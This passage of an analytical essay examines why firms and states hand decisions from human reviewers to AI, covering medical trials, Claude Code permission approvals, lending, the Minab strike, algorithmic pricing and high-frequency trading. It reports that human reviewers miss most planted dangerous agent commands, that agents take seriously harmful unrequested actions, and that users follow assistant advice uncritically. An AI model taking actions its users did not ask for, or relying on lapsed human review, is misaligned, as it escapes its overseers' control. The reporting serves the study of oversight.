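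On these averages, a firm that employs people gains by giving them AI. But if a firm already uses AI for a task it does better than people, adding a person with the last word usually reduces accuracy, and the firm must also pay that person. Results varied widely between experiments, and combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 review found only three experiments that had fixed such a division in advance.

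Medicine shows how much the design of the collaboration matters. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided group. In a later trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians used a system that compared their diagnosis with its own and commented on where they disagreed. They scored 82% to 85%, against 75% with traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, but its lead over the assisted clinicians was not statistically significant. The better design helped the clinicians considerably, but the trial gave hospitals no evidence that involving a clinician improved on the AI's own diagnoses.

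The case for keeping people is stronger when they work in groups with AI. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI models were more accurate than people alone or AI alone, because people and machines made different errors, which tended to cancel out. Such a group pools several opinions, whereas a reviewer approves or rejects one. The best results also came from groups with several people, so an employer would have to pay several people to judge each case. A hospital might pay for that when an illness is rare and dangerous, but a bank is unlikely to do so for a small loan.

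Chess shows how a useful human partner can stop being useful. After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which players could consult computers. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament of this kind. They finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers and of Hydra, one of the strongest chess machines of the time. The amateurs were good at choosing which program to trust in each position. Over the next decade or so, programs improved until even a grandmaster who overruled the best of them was far more likely to make a mistake than to correct one. In the formula, *p* fell until *r* was zero or negative.

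Human reviewers may remain useful in lending for longer than they did in chess. A chess program has the full board position and a fixed goal, so its human partner has no private information to add. A loan officer might know that the largest employer in town is about to close. That knowledge is a reason to keep the officer only until someone enters it into the software.

### Approving without looking

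Most people in these experiments knew that judging cases was their job, but reviewers in daily work often have another job at the same time. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked its user for permission before running a command that might do damage. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not show carelessness. But 62% of users have at some point switched off the requests or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off.

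Anthropic tested human reviewers' attention with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks. At some point in each session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%, while an automated check stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers stopped about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

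The testers stopped six commands that the automated check would have allowed. A person reviewing alongside the check would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Few owners would pay a reviewer for that gain unless the remaining errors were catastrophic.

Anthropic sells the product and benefits if people let it run longer. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. Artificiality is less of a problem in data from real use, though users chose their own settings. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on most of its plans. It still advises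 people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

Users still exercise some judgment. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its requests to run a command, which suggests they look harder at where the work is going than at the individual steps. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a repost of an Anthropic study from February 2026, reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), another copy of the study, adds that interruptions rise over the same period from 5% of turns to about 9%. With experience, users seem to watch and step in rather than check every step. This resembles the bank that reviews only doubtful applications, except that the user has to notice which moments are doubtful.

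Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, explain why supervising an agent is difficult. The agent produces plans, reasoning and commands faster than anyone can read them, while the user is trying to get something else done. Programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes the automated tests. Long use of automation also weakens the skills reviewers need. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in pauses that make people think, and employers to train reviewers and rotate them before they tire.

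These remedies might well raise *r*, but they also raise *s*, because pauses slow the work and rotation needs more staff. An owner who would not pay for a ten-minute review has little reason to pay for a better twenty-minute one unless it catches far more errors. Laws that require human oversight can keep a reviewer in place, but the owner can still save money by shortening each review.

### Following advice about one's own life

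People also give up decisions when no employer is trying to save on review. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. In some, users repeatedly asked for the exact words to send to a romantic partner and appeared to send them unchanged. Some users later regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

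Severe cases were rare, and the most common severe type, which concerned false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Among rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether people's behaviour had changed or different people were giving ratings. Users gave moderate and severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average.

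People bear most of the loss from a bad decision about their own relationship, so losses that fall on others cannot explain why they accept such advice unexamined. Wiener's explanation, that people dislike making decisions, fits better. The high ratings also suggest that a company that trains its assistant on users' approval could end up encouraging the habit. But the study does not reliably show how often people hand over decisions. It mostly measured the potential for harm, because a conversation rarely shows what someone did afterwards, and it did not count people who followed sensible advice without thinking about it.

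### Maven and the strike on Minab

The hardest recent case is the Maven Smart System, which the American military used in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Maven, made by Palantir, analyses data from satellites, drones, radar and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a critical commentary, reports that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes.

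O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. Although a thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, each review can take longer because many people can work at once and planners can prepare targets before a war. Giving each target an hour of one person's attention would require about 42 people on duty around the clock, which a large military could easily staff. But Steven Feldstein, a former American official whom O'Connor interviewed, said that in practice the time for reviewing targets was "exceedingly small".

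On the first day of the war, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children, and other counts differ slightly. News reports citing American officials say the United States carried out the strike, and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) explains that the site had changed but the military had not adequately updated its records. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter hostile to the administration, summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an internal Pentagon review also blamed staffing cuts.

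The parties disagree about who was responsible. President Trump publicly blamed Iran, according to Erfan, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Press TV's *How US-Israeli war machine used AI and flawed intelligence* (2026), from Iranian state media, accuses the United States and Israel of inadequate human oversight. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school as a target. It also cites a United Nations mission that found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said he believed a person had made the final decision. Outlook India reported in September 2026 that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

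Several of these statements could be true together. Someone may have approved the strike, and the software may have worked as designed on a record that was years out of date. If Petraeus is right, a person had formal control. Effective control would also have required enough time and information to discover that the building was a school. It is not clear from the public evidence whether that person had either.

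People also make such mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed human error. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on preventing civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether anyone checks the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. He said militaries rarely ask for AI tools with features that protect civilians, and so do not get them. Under the condition for keeping a reviewer, they probably have little reason to ask, because an attacker that hits the wrong building loses a missile and suffers some political damage, while the people inside bear almost all of the loss.

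After the strike, the American command for the region tightened its targeting procedures and used AI more to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). If software compares old records with recent images more reliably than hurried analysts do, the change could save lives. It would also mean that the person who approves a strike relies on one machine to choose the target and another to check it.

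## Why competition turns a saving into a pressure

A bank that could save $19.50 per application by replacing its loan officers with software can choose not to. Its shareholders then earn less than they might, but the bank can stay in business. Once a rival has switched and lowered its rates, though, the bank also loses customers if it keeps its loan officers.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind firms that give AI systems substantial control, possibly until they cannot compete at all. They attribute part of this gap to the state, because employers must pay taxes and social contributions on human labour and meet safety rules for it, but face few equivalent costs for AI systems.

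### Two firms and one choice

Suppose two banks each decide whether to keep people in charge of lending or hand the decisions to software. The table gives invented yearly profits in millions of dollars, with Bank A's first.

| | Bank B keeps people | Bank B hands over |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A keeps people | 10, 10 | 5, 13 |
| Bank A hands over | 13, 5 | 8, 8 |

If Bank B keeps its people, Bank A earns 13 by handing decisions to machines and 10 by keeping its own people. If Bank B hands over its decisions, Bank A earns 8 by doing the same and 5 by keeping its people. Bank A earns more by handing over in either case, and the same is true for Bank B. Both therefore hand over and earn 8 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept their people. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Even if each bank predicts this outcome perfectly, it still does best by handing over.

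Suppose each bank earned 12 instead of 8 when both switch. Holding out against a rival that has switched would then cost a bank 7 instead of 3, so the pressure to switch would be stronger. But both banks would end up richer than they started. Many useful inventions have spread through competition in this way, and few people regret them.

The argument therefore needs a loss that the banks don't take into account when they choose, and their profits alone don't show whether there is one. If each bank earns $8 million instead of $10 million because it has cut its interest rates, borrowers have gained what the banks lost. There can also be a loss when each bank earns $12 million. If each handover costs applicants $3 million in wrongly refused loans, the two banks and the applicants together end up with $18 million instead of $20 million.

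Real banks also face each other year after year. Suppose each promises to keep people for as long as the other does, and to hand over for good if the other breaks the promise. Let *δ* now stand for what a dollar of next year's profit is worth to a bank today. Breaking the promise brings 13 this year and 8 in every later year, compared with 10 every year for keeping it. Keeping it pays if

10/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 13 + 8*δ*/(1 − *δ*),

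which means that *δ* must be at least 0.6. Two reasonably patient banks could therefore resist the pressure. Hundreds of banks would find it harder, and a newcomer that runs on software from its first day never made the promise.

### Losses that no firm pays for

Harm to applicants is the simplest example of a loss that competing firms can ignore. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) propose another that falls on the firms themselves. A firm that replaces workers with AI keeps the whole saving, but because workers are also customers, their lost spending reduces sales throughout the sector. If the sector has *N* equal firms, that firm bears only 1/*N* of the lost sales.

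In the model, each task that a firm automates saves it *s* in wages and removes *ℓ* of spending on the sector's products. Further tasks are harder to automate, and *k* measures how quickly the difficulty rises. Each firm automates a share of its tasks equal to

(*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*,

whereas the firms' joint profit would be highest at

(*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*.

(Both formulas apply when the result lies between 0 and 1.)

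For example, suppose a worker costs $100 a day and AI does the same work for $30, so *s* is $70. The displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost income elsewhere and would have spent half of the remaining $70 on the sector's products, so *ℓ* is $35. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate their argument with the same proportions. With *k* at $100, the results are as follows.

| Firms in the sector | Share of tasks automated | Daily profit gained per original worker |
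|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | $6.13 |
| 2 | 52.5% | $4.59 |
| 10 | 66.5% | $1.16 |
| Very many | 70% | $0 |

A monopolist stops automating at the point that is best for its owners. In a crowded sector, firms automate twice as much and gain nothing from it. Better AI increases this excess automation because each firm hopes to take customers from the others, but these gains cancel out. Of the six remedies that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas examine, only a tax on automation equal to the lost spending removes the excess.

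The basic model probably overstates the harm. In it, firms keep producing as much as before, and the lost spending only lowers the price. Anyone who still has an income can therefore buy more with it, but the model omits this gain because it measures welfare by profits and wages. The loss in the model also comes from dismissals, but a firm can hand decisions to machines without dismissing anyone.

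Decisions can also get worse because everyone relies on the same machine. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, study two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own human evaluator or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives every client the same ranking. The firms hire in random order. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to hire gets the algorithm's second choice. If they use separate evaluators, the second firm often gets its own evaluator's first choice, and that independent opinion has some value.

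Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly natural conditions, an algorithm can be accurate enough that each of two firms prefers it whatever the other does, yet both end up with worse hires than if they had kept their human evaluators. In a small example based on one of the standard ranking models they discuss, three candidates are worth $20,000, $10,000 and nothing to either firm. A human evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57.1% of the time, and the algorithm 59.8%. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire.

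| | Rival uses a person | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a person | $12,415 | $12,288 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | $12,766 | $12,358 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, but both firms lose only $57, or less than half a percent. The dilemma exists only when the algorithm ranks the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. If the algorithm is less accurate, a firm does better to use a person when its rival uses the algorithm. If it is more accurate, both firms gain by using it.

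More general results also suggest that the harm is limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) measures the loss in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model and concludes that selfish choices are "not that bad". *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) finds at most a modest loss when firms can choose whether to adopt, and points out that one shared algorithm could pool the information that separate ones would have used. These calculations leave out the more familiar danger that lenders using the same credit model will fail together when the economy changes.

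### Selection without intention

Competition could also shift decisions to machines without any manager comparing payoffs. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon only the people on that road are still travelling, although none of them knew where the petrol was. Similarly, firms that make a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their managers were thinking.

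One of Alchian's examples resembles the handover of decisions to machines. Suppose wages rise, and every businessman truthfully reports that he has not adjusted his work force. Firms that happen to use less labour relative to capital now have lower costs and are more likely to survive. The average firm therefore comes to use less labour, even though no firm has changed.

A firm only has to be better than its actual rivals to survive. As Alchian put it, the fastest runner wins a race "even if all the competitors loaf". If every bank keeps its loan officers, the industry could therefore stay inefficient for a long time, and the pressure would begin only when some bank tried software.

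Alchian also expected firms to copy whatever successful ones had in common. Imitation spares managers from making original decisions that would be "inexcusable" if they went wrong. This resembles Wiener's remark that people use machines to avoid blame. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion about AI within a year. Managers who see Block as successful may copy it before anyone knows whether the cuts worked.

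Milton Friedman went further in his 1953 essay "The Methodology of Positive Economics", arguing that economists could treat firms as if they maximised profit, because firms that behaved very differently would be unlikely to stay in business for long. If so, a bank with needlessly expensive loan officers is unlikely to survive. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), by the historian Clément Levallois, evolutionary economists hail Alchian's article as a revival of their approach, while mainstream economists value it as a defence of profit maximisation.

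The economist Sidney Winter objected in 1964 that selection produces Friedman's result only under demanding conditions. A firm that succeeds by luck has to keep doing whatever made it succeed, and it has to use its profits to grow. A very efficient family bank that pays out all its earnings never takes much business from anyone. If the market changes faster than selection works, the firms growing today may be unsuited to tomorrow's conditions.

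Winter and Richard Nelson developed these ideas in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). In their theory, firms mostly follow routines and may search for better ones only when profits fall below an acceptable level. A bank with acceptable profits might never work out how much lending software would save it.

Selection is also slow when the saving is a small part of total costs. In the loan example, software cuts the cost of a decision by 24%. If such decisions make up 5% of a bank's costs, the bank saves only 1.2% overall. If banks that use software therefore grow 1.2% a year faster than the others, and start with a tenth of the market, they would need about 184 years to reach half of it. With an advantage ten times as large, they would need 19 years.

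Imitation can be much faster than selection, since a bank can buy the software within months. But selection can also be fast if a small advantage determines who gets the business, as in the race for speed among securities traders.

### How weakly markets select

Chad Syverson's survey *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) gives evidence that markets do not quickly eliminate inefficient firms, since productivity varies widely within the same industry. In a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity produces almost twice as much from the same measured inputs as a plant at the 10th. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found average ratios of more than five to one in China and India. Some of the gap may reflect differences in price or quality that the data miss, but it is hard to explain all of it that way.

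Better management practices also spread slowly. For *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave free consulting to large textile firms near Mumbai. The consultants introduced ordinary practices, such as recording defects and tracking inventory, and productivity rose by 17% in the first year. Many owners had not known about these practices or had doubted they would be profitable. Winter's conditions for effective selection were missing, because tariffs protected the firms from foreign competition and owners' reluctance to trust managers from outside the family made it hard for well-run firms to expand.

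Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a similar point about AI in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Two of them had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*.

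This evidence is a good reason to doubt that rivals will soon ruin a bank that keeps its loan officers. It is less useful for predicting where the industry will end up, because even a weak pressure in one direction can have a large effect over several decades. Lending software may also spread faster than good management did in Mumbai, because its supplier has a strong interest in finding buyers and a new bank that starts without loan officers has no existing organisation to change.

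Kapoor and colleagues also do not want to keep every bottleneck. They ask, for example, how regulators could make drug testing faster. Such reforms could bring large benefits, but in competitive industries they would also give people less time to notice and correct a bad handover of decisions to machines.

### Committing to a machine

A firm can sometimes gain by handing decisions to a machine that is neither cheaper than a person nor better at deciding. John Vickers (1985), and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd (1987), showed that an owner who delegates decisions to a manager can earn more by choosing one whose goal is something other than the owner's profit, because this changes how rivals behave.

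Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of $40 a unit. The market price is $130 minus the total number of units they make. If both firms maximise profit, each makes 30 units, the price is $70, and each earns $900. Now one owner lets software choose the firm's output and programs it to act as if a unit cost only $22. The rival knows this, expects the firm to produce more, and cuts its own output to 24 units. The software sets output at 42 units, and its owner earns $1,008 while the rival earns $576.

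The rival can adopt the same kind of software. Each firm then makes 36 units and earns only $648, so the owners are in a prisoner's dilemma. But the price falls from $70 to $58, and buyers gain $792 in total, more than the $504 the two firms lose, so competition can benefit the public even when it harms every competitor.

The strategy works only if the rival believes the owner will not cut production back to a more profitable level. The owner could secretly change a human manager's contract. An owner who publishes the software's instructions and gives up the power to overrule it is more convincing. A human reviewer would be a disadvantage here even if review were free and accurate, because the reviewer's power to intervene would weaken the commitment.

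Fershtman and Judd found the opposite effect when firms compete by setting prices instead of quantities. Owners then do better with agents who care less about sales, and prices go up.

### German petrol stations

German petrol stations are a good place to look for such effects because they change prices often and their prices are public. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. The software's developers say that most users let it set prices without human intervention.

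No public record showed which stations had adopted the software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in how often a station changed its prices, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how it responded to oil prices and to the weather. Clark and Ershov (2023) explain the method in a summary with the same title. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met the test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

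Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. To reduce this problem, the researchers used the share of adopters within each brand, because a brand's headquarters might help its stations pay for the software. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%. Stations without a local rival saw no increase. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40%. An early draft by Assad and colleagues put the average increase at 9%, so the size of the effect is less certain than the finding that it depends on local rivals also adopting.

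After all the stations in a market had adopted the software, each was more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting its own price. A station gains very little by undercutting a rival that will match it at once. In the repeated game between the two banks, a bank that broke its promise earned 13 for a year before the other responded. With fast software, the equivalent gain might last only minutes, so high prices are easier to sustain. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence that anyone behaved anticompetitively, and they point out that in most countries a firm does not break competition law just by deciding on its own to use such software.

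The study only partly supports the premise about competitive pressure. In small markets, a station that adopted the software alone gained no extra margin, so its rival may have been under little pressure to follow, though margins do not show whether the rival lost customers. Where every station adopted it, the owners were like the banks that earn 12, and motorists bore the loss. Handing pricing to the software softened competition, but it also gave the stations a good reason to keep using it.

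### The price of holding out

The pressure can grow as more people give in to it. A game in *MAD Chairs* (Santos-Lang and Homan, 2025) helps show why. The game has more players than places, and a player wins only by choosing a place that nobody else chooses. In one version, five players each press one of four buttons, and anyone alone on a button wins $10. At most three players can win each round, with the other two sharing a button. Santos-Lang and Homan apply the same structure to hospital beds, shelf space in shops and opportunities to take part in a group decision.

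Santos-Lang and Homan compare taking turns with letting the same players win every time, which they call a caste strategy. They prove that if players have only these two strategies and switch whenever that improves their long-run results, everyone ends up taking turns or getting the same average result. Taking turns properly requires a record of who owes favours to whom, which software could easily keep. But when Santos-Lang and Homan tried five language models in early experiments, four suggested strategies that could be improved on, and the fifth, DeepSeek, could not convincingly justify its own.

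Now suppose some players follow software that sends them to different buttons and shares out the losses fairly, while the rest choose at random. The table shows what a player can expect to win per round.

| Other players who follow the software | Player chooses at random | Player follows the software |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.16 | $3.16 |
| 1 | $3.16 | $4.22 |
| 2 | $2.81 | $5.63 |
| 3 | $1.88 | $7.50 |
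| 4 | $0 | $6.00 |

Choosing for oneself costs nothing if nobody else uses the software, but about $1 a round if one other player does, almost $3 if two do, and around $6 if three or four do. Holdouts lose money because they miss the benefits of coordination and because the coordinated players leave fewer buttons free. Real people can talk and remember earlier rounds, so they would probably do better than random choice, and these costs are likely to be overestimates.

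Everyone ends up winning more money, $6.00 a round instead of $3.16, so any loss has to come from the value people place on choosing for themselves. Freundt, Herz and Kopp found in *Choosing (not) to choose* that most people value making their own choices even when it brings no other benefit, while a substantial minority would rather not choose.

Suppose one of the players values making their own choices at $5 a round. Before anyone uses the software, that player gets $3.16 in winnings and $5 in satisfaction, or $8.16 in total. If three others start following the software, holding out costs more than $5, so the player joins them. Once all five have joined, the player gets $6.00, $2.16 less than at the start. A player who valued choosing at only $2 would have gained 84 cents. People who dislike making decisions could therefore adopt the software first and eventually push the others to use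 it too, and whether that is harmful depends on how much the others mind.

Players who coordinate can also exclude others on purpose. With three players and two places, each player wins a third of the time if all three take turns. Santos-Lang and Homan show that two of them can raise their own share to a half by treating the third as someone who cannot learn the rules.

### Monopolies, public bodies and rival states

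A monopolist has no rival to undercut it. It still has Wiener's reason to replace clerks with cheaper machines, but it can keep the clerks for as long as its owners accept a lower profit. It can also reverse a handover without losing customers to a competitor. The pressure may return through the stock market if investors buy the company to make the saving themselves.

Public bodies feel the pressure mainly through their budgets. Suppose a benefits office has $8 million a year and decides 100,000 applications at $80 each, the officer's cost in the loan example. If applications rise to 120,000 and the budget stays the same, the office can spend only $66.67 on each. Officers are now too expensive, while software at $60.50 is affordable. (Here the cost of errors has to fall on the office's own budget, as it does on the bank's.)

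Competition also does less to correct a public body that hands decisions to machines badly. A borrower whom one bank wrongly refuses can apply to another, but a benefits claimant usually has no second office to try, so courts and elections have to correct the mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues worry that elections could become less effective too, because a state funded by taxes on AI profits instead of its citizens' labour would have little incentive to keep representing them.

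Selection works poorly on states, because there are few of them and they rarely disappear, but fear of a rival can take its place. Suppose two states are deciding whether to let machines control some of their weapons, and neither wants to attack. If both keep people in control, each gets a payoff of 10. If both hand control to machines, each gets 8. If only one hands over control, it gets 9 and its rival gets −100, because the rival might lose a war.

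Each state would rather keep people if it were sure the other was doing so. But if *p* is the probability that the rival has handed decisions to machines, keeping people is worth 10 − 110*p* on average and handing over is worth 9 − *p*. Handing over is therefore better once *p* exceeds 1/109, or about 0.9%. Two peaceful states could both hand over because neither could rule out a small chance that the other already had. Unlike the two banks in the prisoner's dilemma, they would both prefer to keep people if each could reliably check what the other was doing.

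## Securities trading, where the handover has already happened

In most industries the argument is still partly a forecast, but in securities trading the handover is largely complete. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) reports that people on trading floors and at desks arranged the large majority of trades as recently as the 1990s and early 2000s. Almost all trading in the major asset classes is now electronic.

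### From the trading floor to software

Software took over two kinds of decision, one in market-making and the other in order placement. A market maker stands ready to trade with anyone and must keep deciding what prices to quote. It might offer to buy a share at $49.99 and sell it at $50.01. The two-cent difference, called the spread, pays for the work and the risk. Order placement involves deciding how to divide an order, such as a pension fund's sale of a million shares, when to send each part and to which exchange.

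*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that by the late 2000s, high-frequency trading firms, whose software posts and cancels quotes within fractions of a second, had taken over market-making on most trading venues. The exchange operator CME closed most of its futures trading pits in Chicago and New York in 2015, when the pits handled about 1% of its futures volume.

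Investors gained as spreads narrowed. Aquilina and colleagues report that the cost of trading clearly fell, mostly before the late 2000s. Narrower spreads also put pressure on human market makers, because a person who needs a two-cent spread to earn a living gets no business from investors who can trade with software at one cent.

India's National Stock Exchange publishes unusually recent figures. NSE's *Market Pulse July 2026* (2026) gives these shares of turnover for algorithmic trading:

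| | Year to March 2015 | Year to March 2020 | Year to March 2025 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 39% | 51% | 55% | 57% |
| Equity derivatives | 50% | 59% | 70% | 66% |

Older estimates, which The TRADE's *Beyond the Data* repeats, put the algorithmic share at 60–73% for American shares and 40–50% for European ones.

These percentages do not measure how often machines choose investments. If a fund manager decides to sell and leaves the timing to software, the sale counts as algorithmic. People still place many orders themselves, and 23% of Indian share turnover in the latest quarter came through mobile phones. Traders have handed the pricing and placing of orders to machines much more completely than the choice of what to own.

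### The race for speed

Once software sets the quotes, the fastest software gains an advantage that has little to do with judgment. Budish, Cramton and Shim explained why in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015).

Suppose a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index trades in New York, where a market maker is offering 1,000 shares at $500.01. Futures on the same index trade in Chicago. The futures price jumps, which makes the fund's shares worth $500.05. The offer is now stale, and whoever accepts it first gains four cents a share, or $40.

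The market maker sees the jump too and tries to cancel the offer. But the exchange processes messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If five equally fast firms react, including the market maker, each has a one-in-five chance of being first. The market maker loses $40 four times out of five, or $32 on average, and each of the other firms gains $8 on average. None of the firms has private information, since all five saw the same price in Chicago.

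Market makers recover this loss through the spread, which investors pay. They need $32 per jump to break even, but they could earn $8 by picking off other firms' stale quotes instead, so they keep quoting only if the spread brings in $40, which means investors pay the whole prize.

Suppose there are 1,000 such jumps a day, worth $40,000 in total or $8,000 per firm, and a faster connection costs $5,000 a day. If only one firm buys the connection, it wins every race and keeps $35,000, while a firm that goes without when the other four buy it gets nothing. So all five firms buy it, each again wins one race in five, and each keeps $3,000. This is the same trap as the two banks' choice, except that the firms are buying speed. Their spending doesn't increase the total they compete for, because prices in Chicago jump no more often and no further than before.

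Firms have spent heavily on speed. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) mentions a private cable project of 2010 that cost $300 million and cut the round trip for data between Chicago and the New York area from about 16 milliseconds to 13. Firms have since bought microwave links and space on rooftops beside exchanges. Budish and colleagues found that price gaps between the Chicago futures and the New York fund typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, while the profit from a typical gap hardly changed. They estimated that trading on these gaps alone was worth about $75 million a year.

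### Five millionths of a second

Races were hard to measure because ordinary market data record the winner's trade but leave out the losers' failed attempts. Aquilina and colleagues obtained the London Stock Exchange's complete message records, including failed attempts, for nine weeks in autumn 2015. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* gives the total as 2.2 billion messages.

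The average stock in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). A person needs roughly a fifth of a second to react to a signal, which is at least 20,000 times as long. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange after the loser's but won because of small random delays in the exchange's computers.

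Races made up 22% of trading volume in these stocks. The average race was worth about £2, but together they cost investors roughly half a basis point, or 50p on a £10,000 trade. Investors effectively paid an average spread of just over 3 basis points, and Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending the races would reduce that spread by about 17%. They estimate that races in stock markets worldwide are worth around $5 billion a year. This is a waste, though a small one for any single investor, and it came after a much larger fall in trading costs.

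In securities trading, the cost of a human reviewer hardly matters because people are too slow. If a market maker had a person approve each cancellation, other traders would trade against its outdated quotes before it could cancel them, even if the person worked for free.

Moderately slow firms have fared better under competition. The six most active firms won 82% of the races, but other participants posted 58% of the quotes that the winners took. The theory allows for this, because the slow market maker in the example loses $40 on every jump but collects $40 through the spread, and so breaks even without paying for the fast connection. A firm can therefore survive being a few microseconds slow, at least if it uses software.

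The London data are now eleven years old, but the races appear to continue. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of trading at CME, finds separate transactions only microseconds apart and treats races as the leading explanation.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling because of worries about European debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. According to The TRADE's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun*, the company's software sold at a target rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. In a similar sale within the previous year, the company had considered price and time and done some of the trading by hand, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken five hours to sell.

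High-frequency firms bought many of the contracts at first, then started selling them to one another. Staff of two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, described this trading in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. In one stretch of about 15 seconds, these firms traded 27,000 contracts among themselves and with others but added only about 200 to their holdings. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's software sold faster, although few buyers wanted to keep what it sold.

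The software had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45:28, when an automatic safeguard at CME paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and prices began to recover. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund's software kept selling into the rising market until 2:51.

By then the trouble had spread to individual stocks. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in value, according to CNNMoney (2010). Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Individual stocks took about 20 minutes to return to normal, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, according to Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash*.

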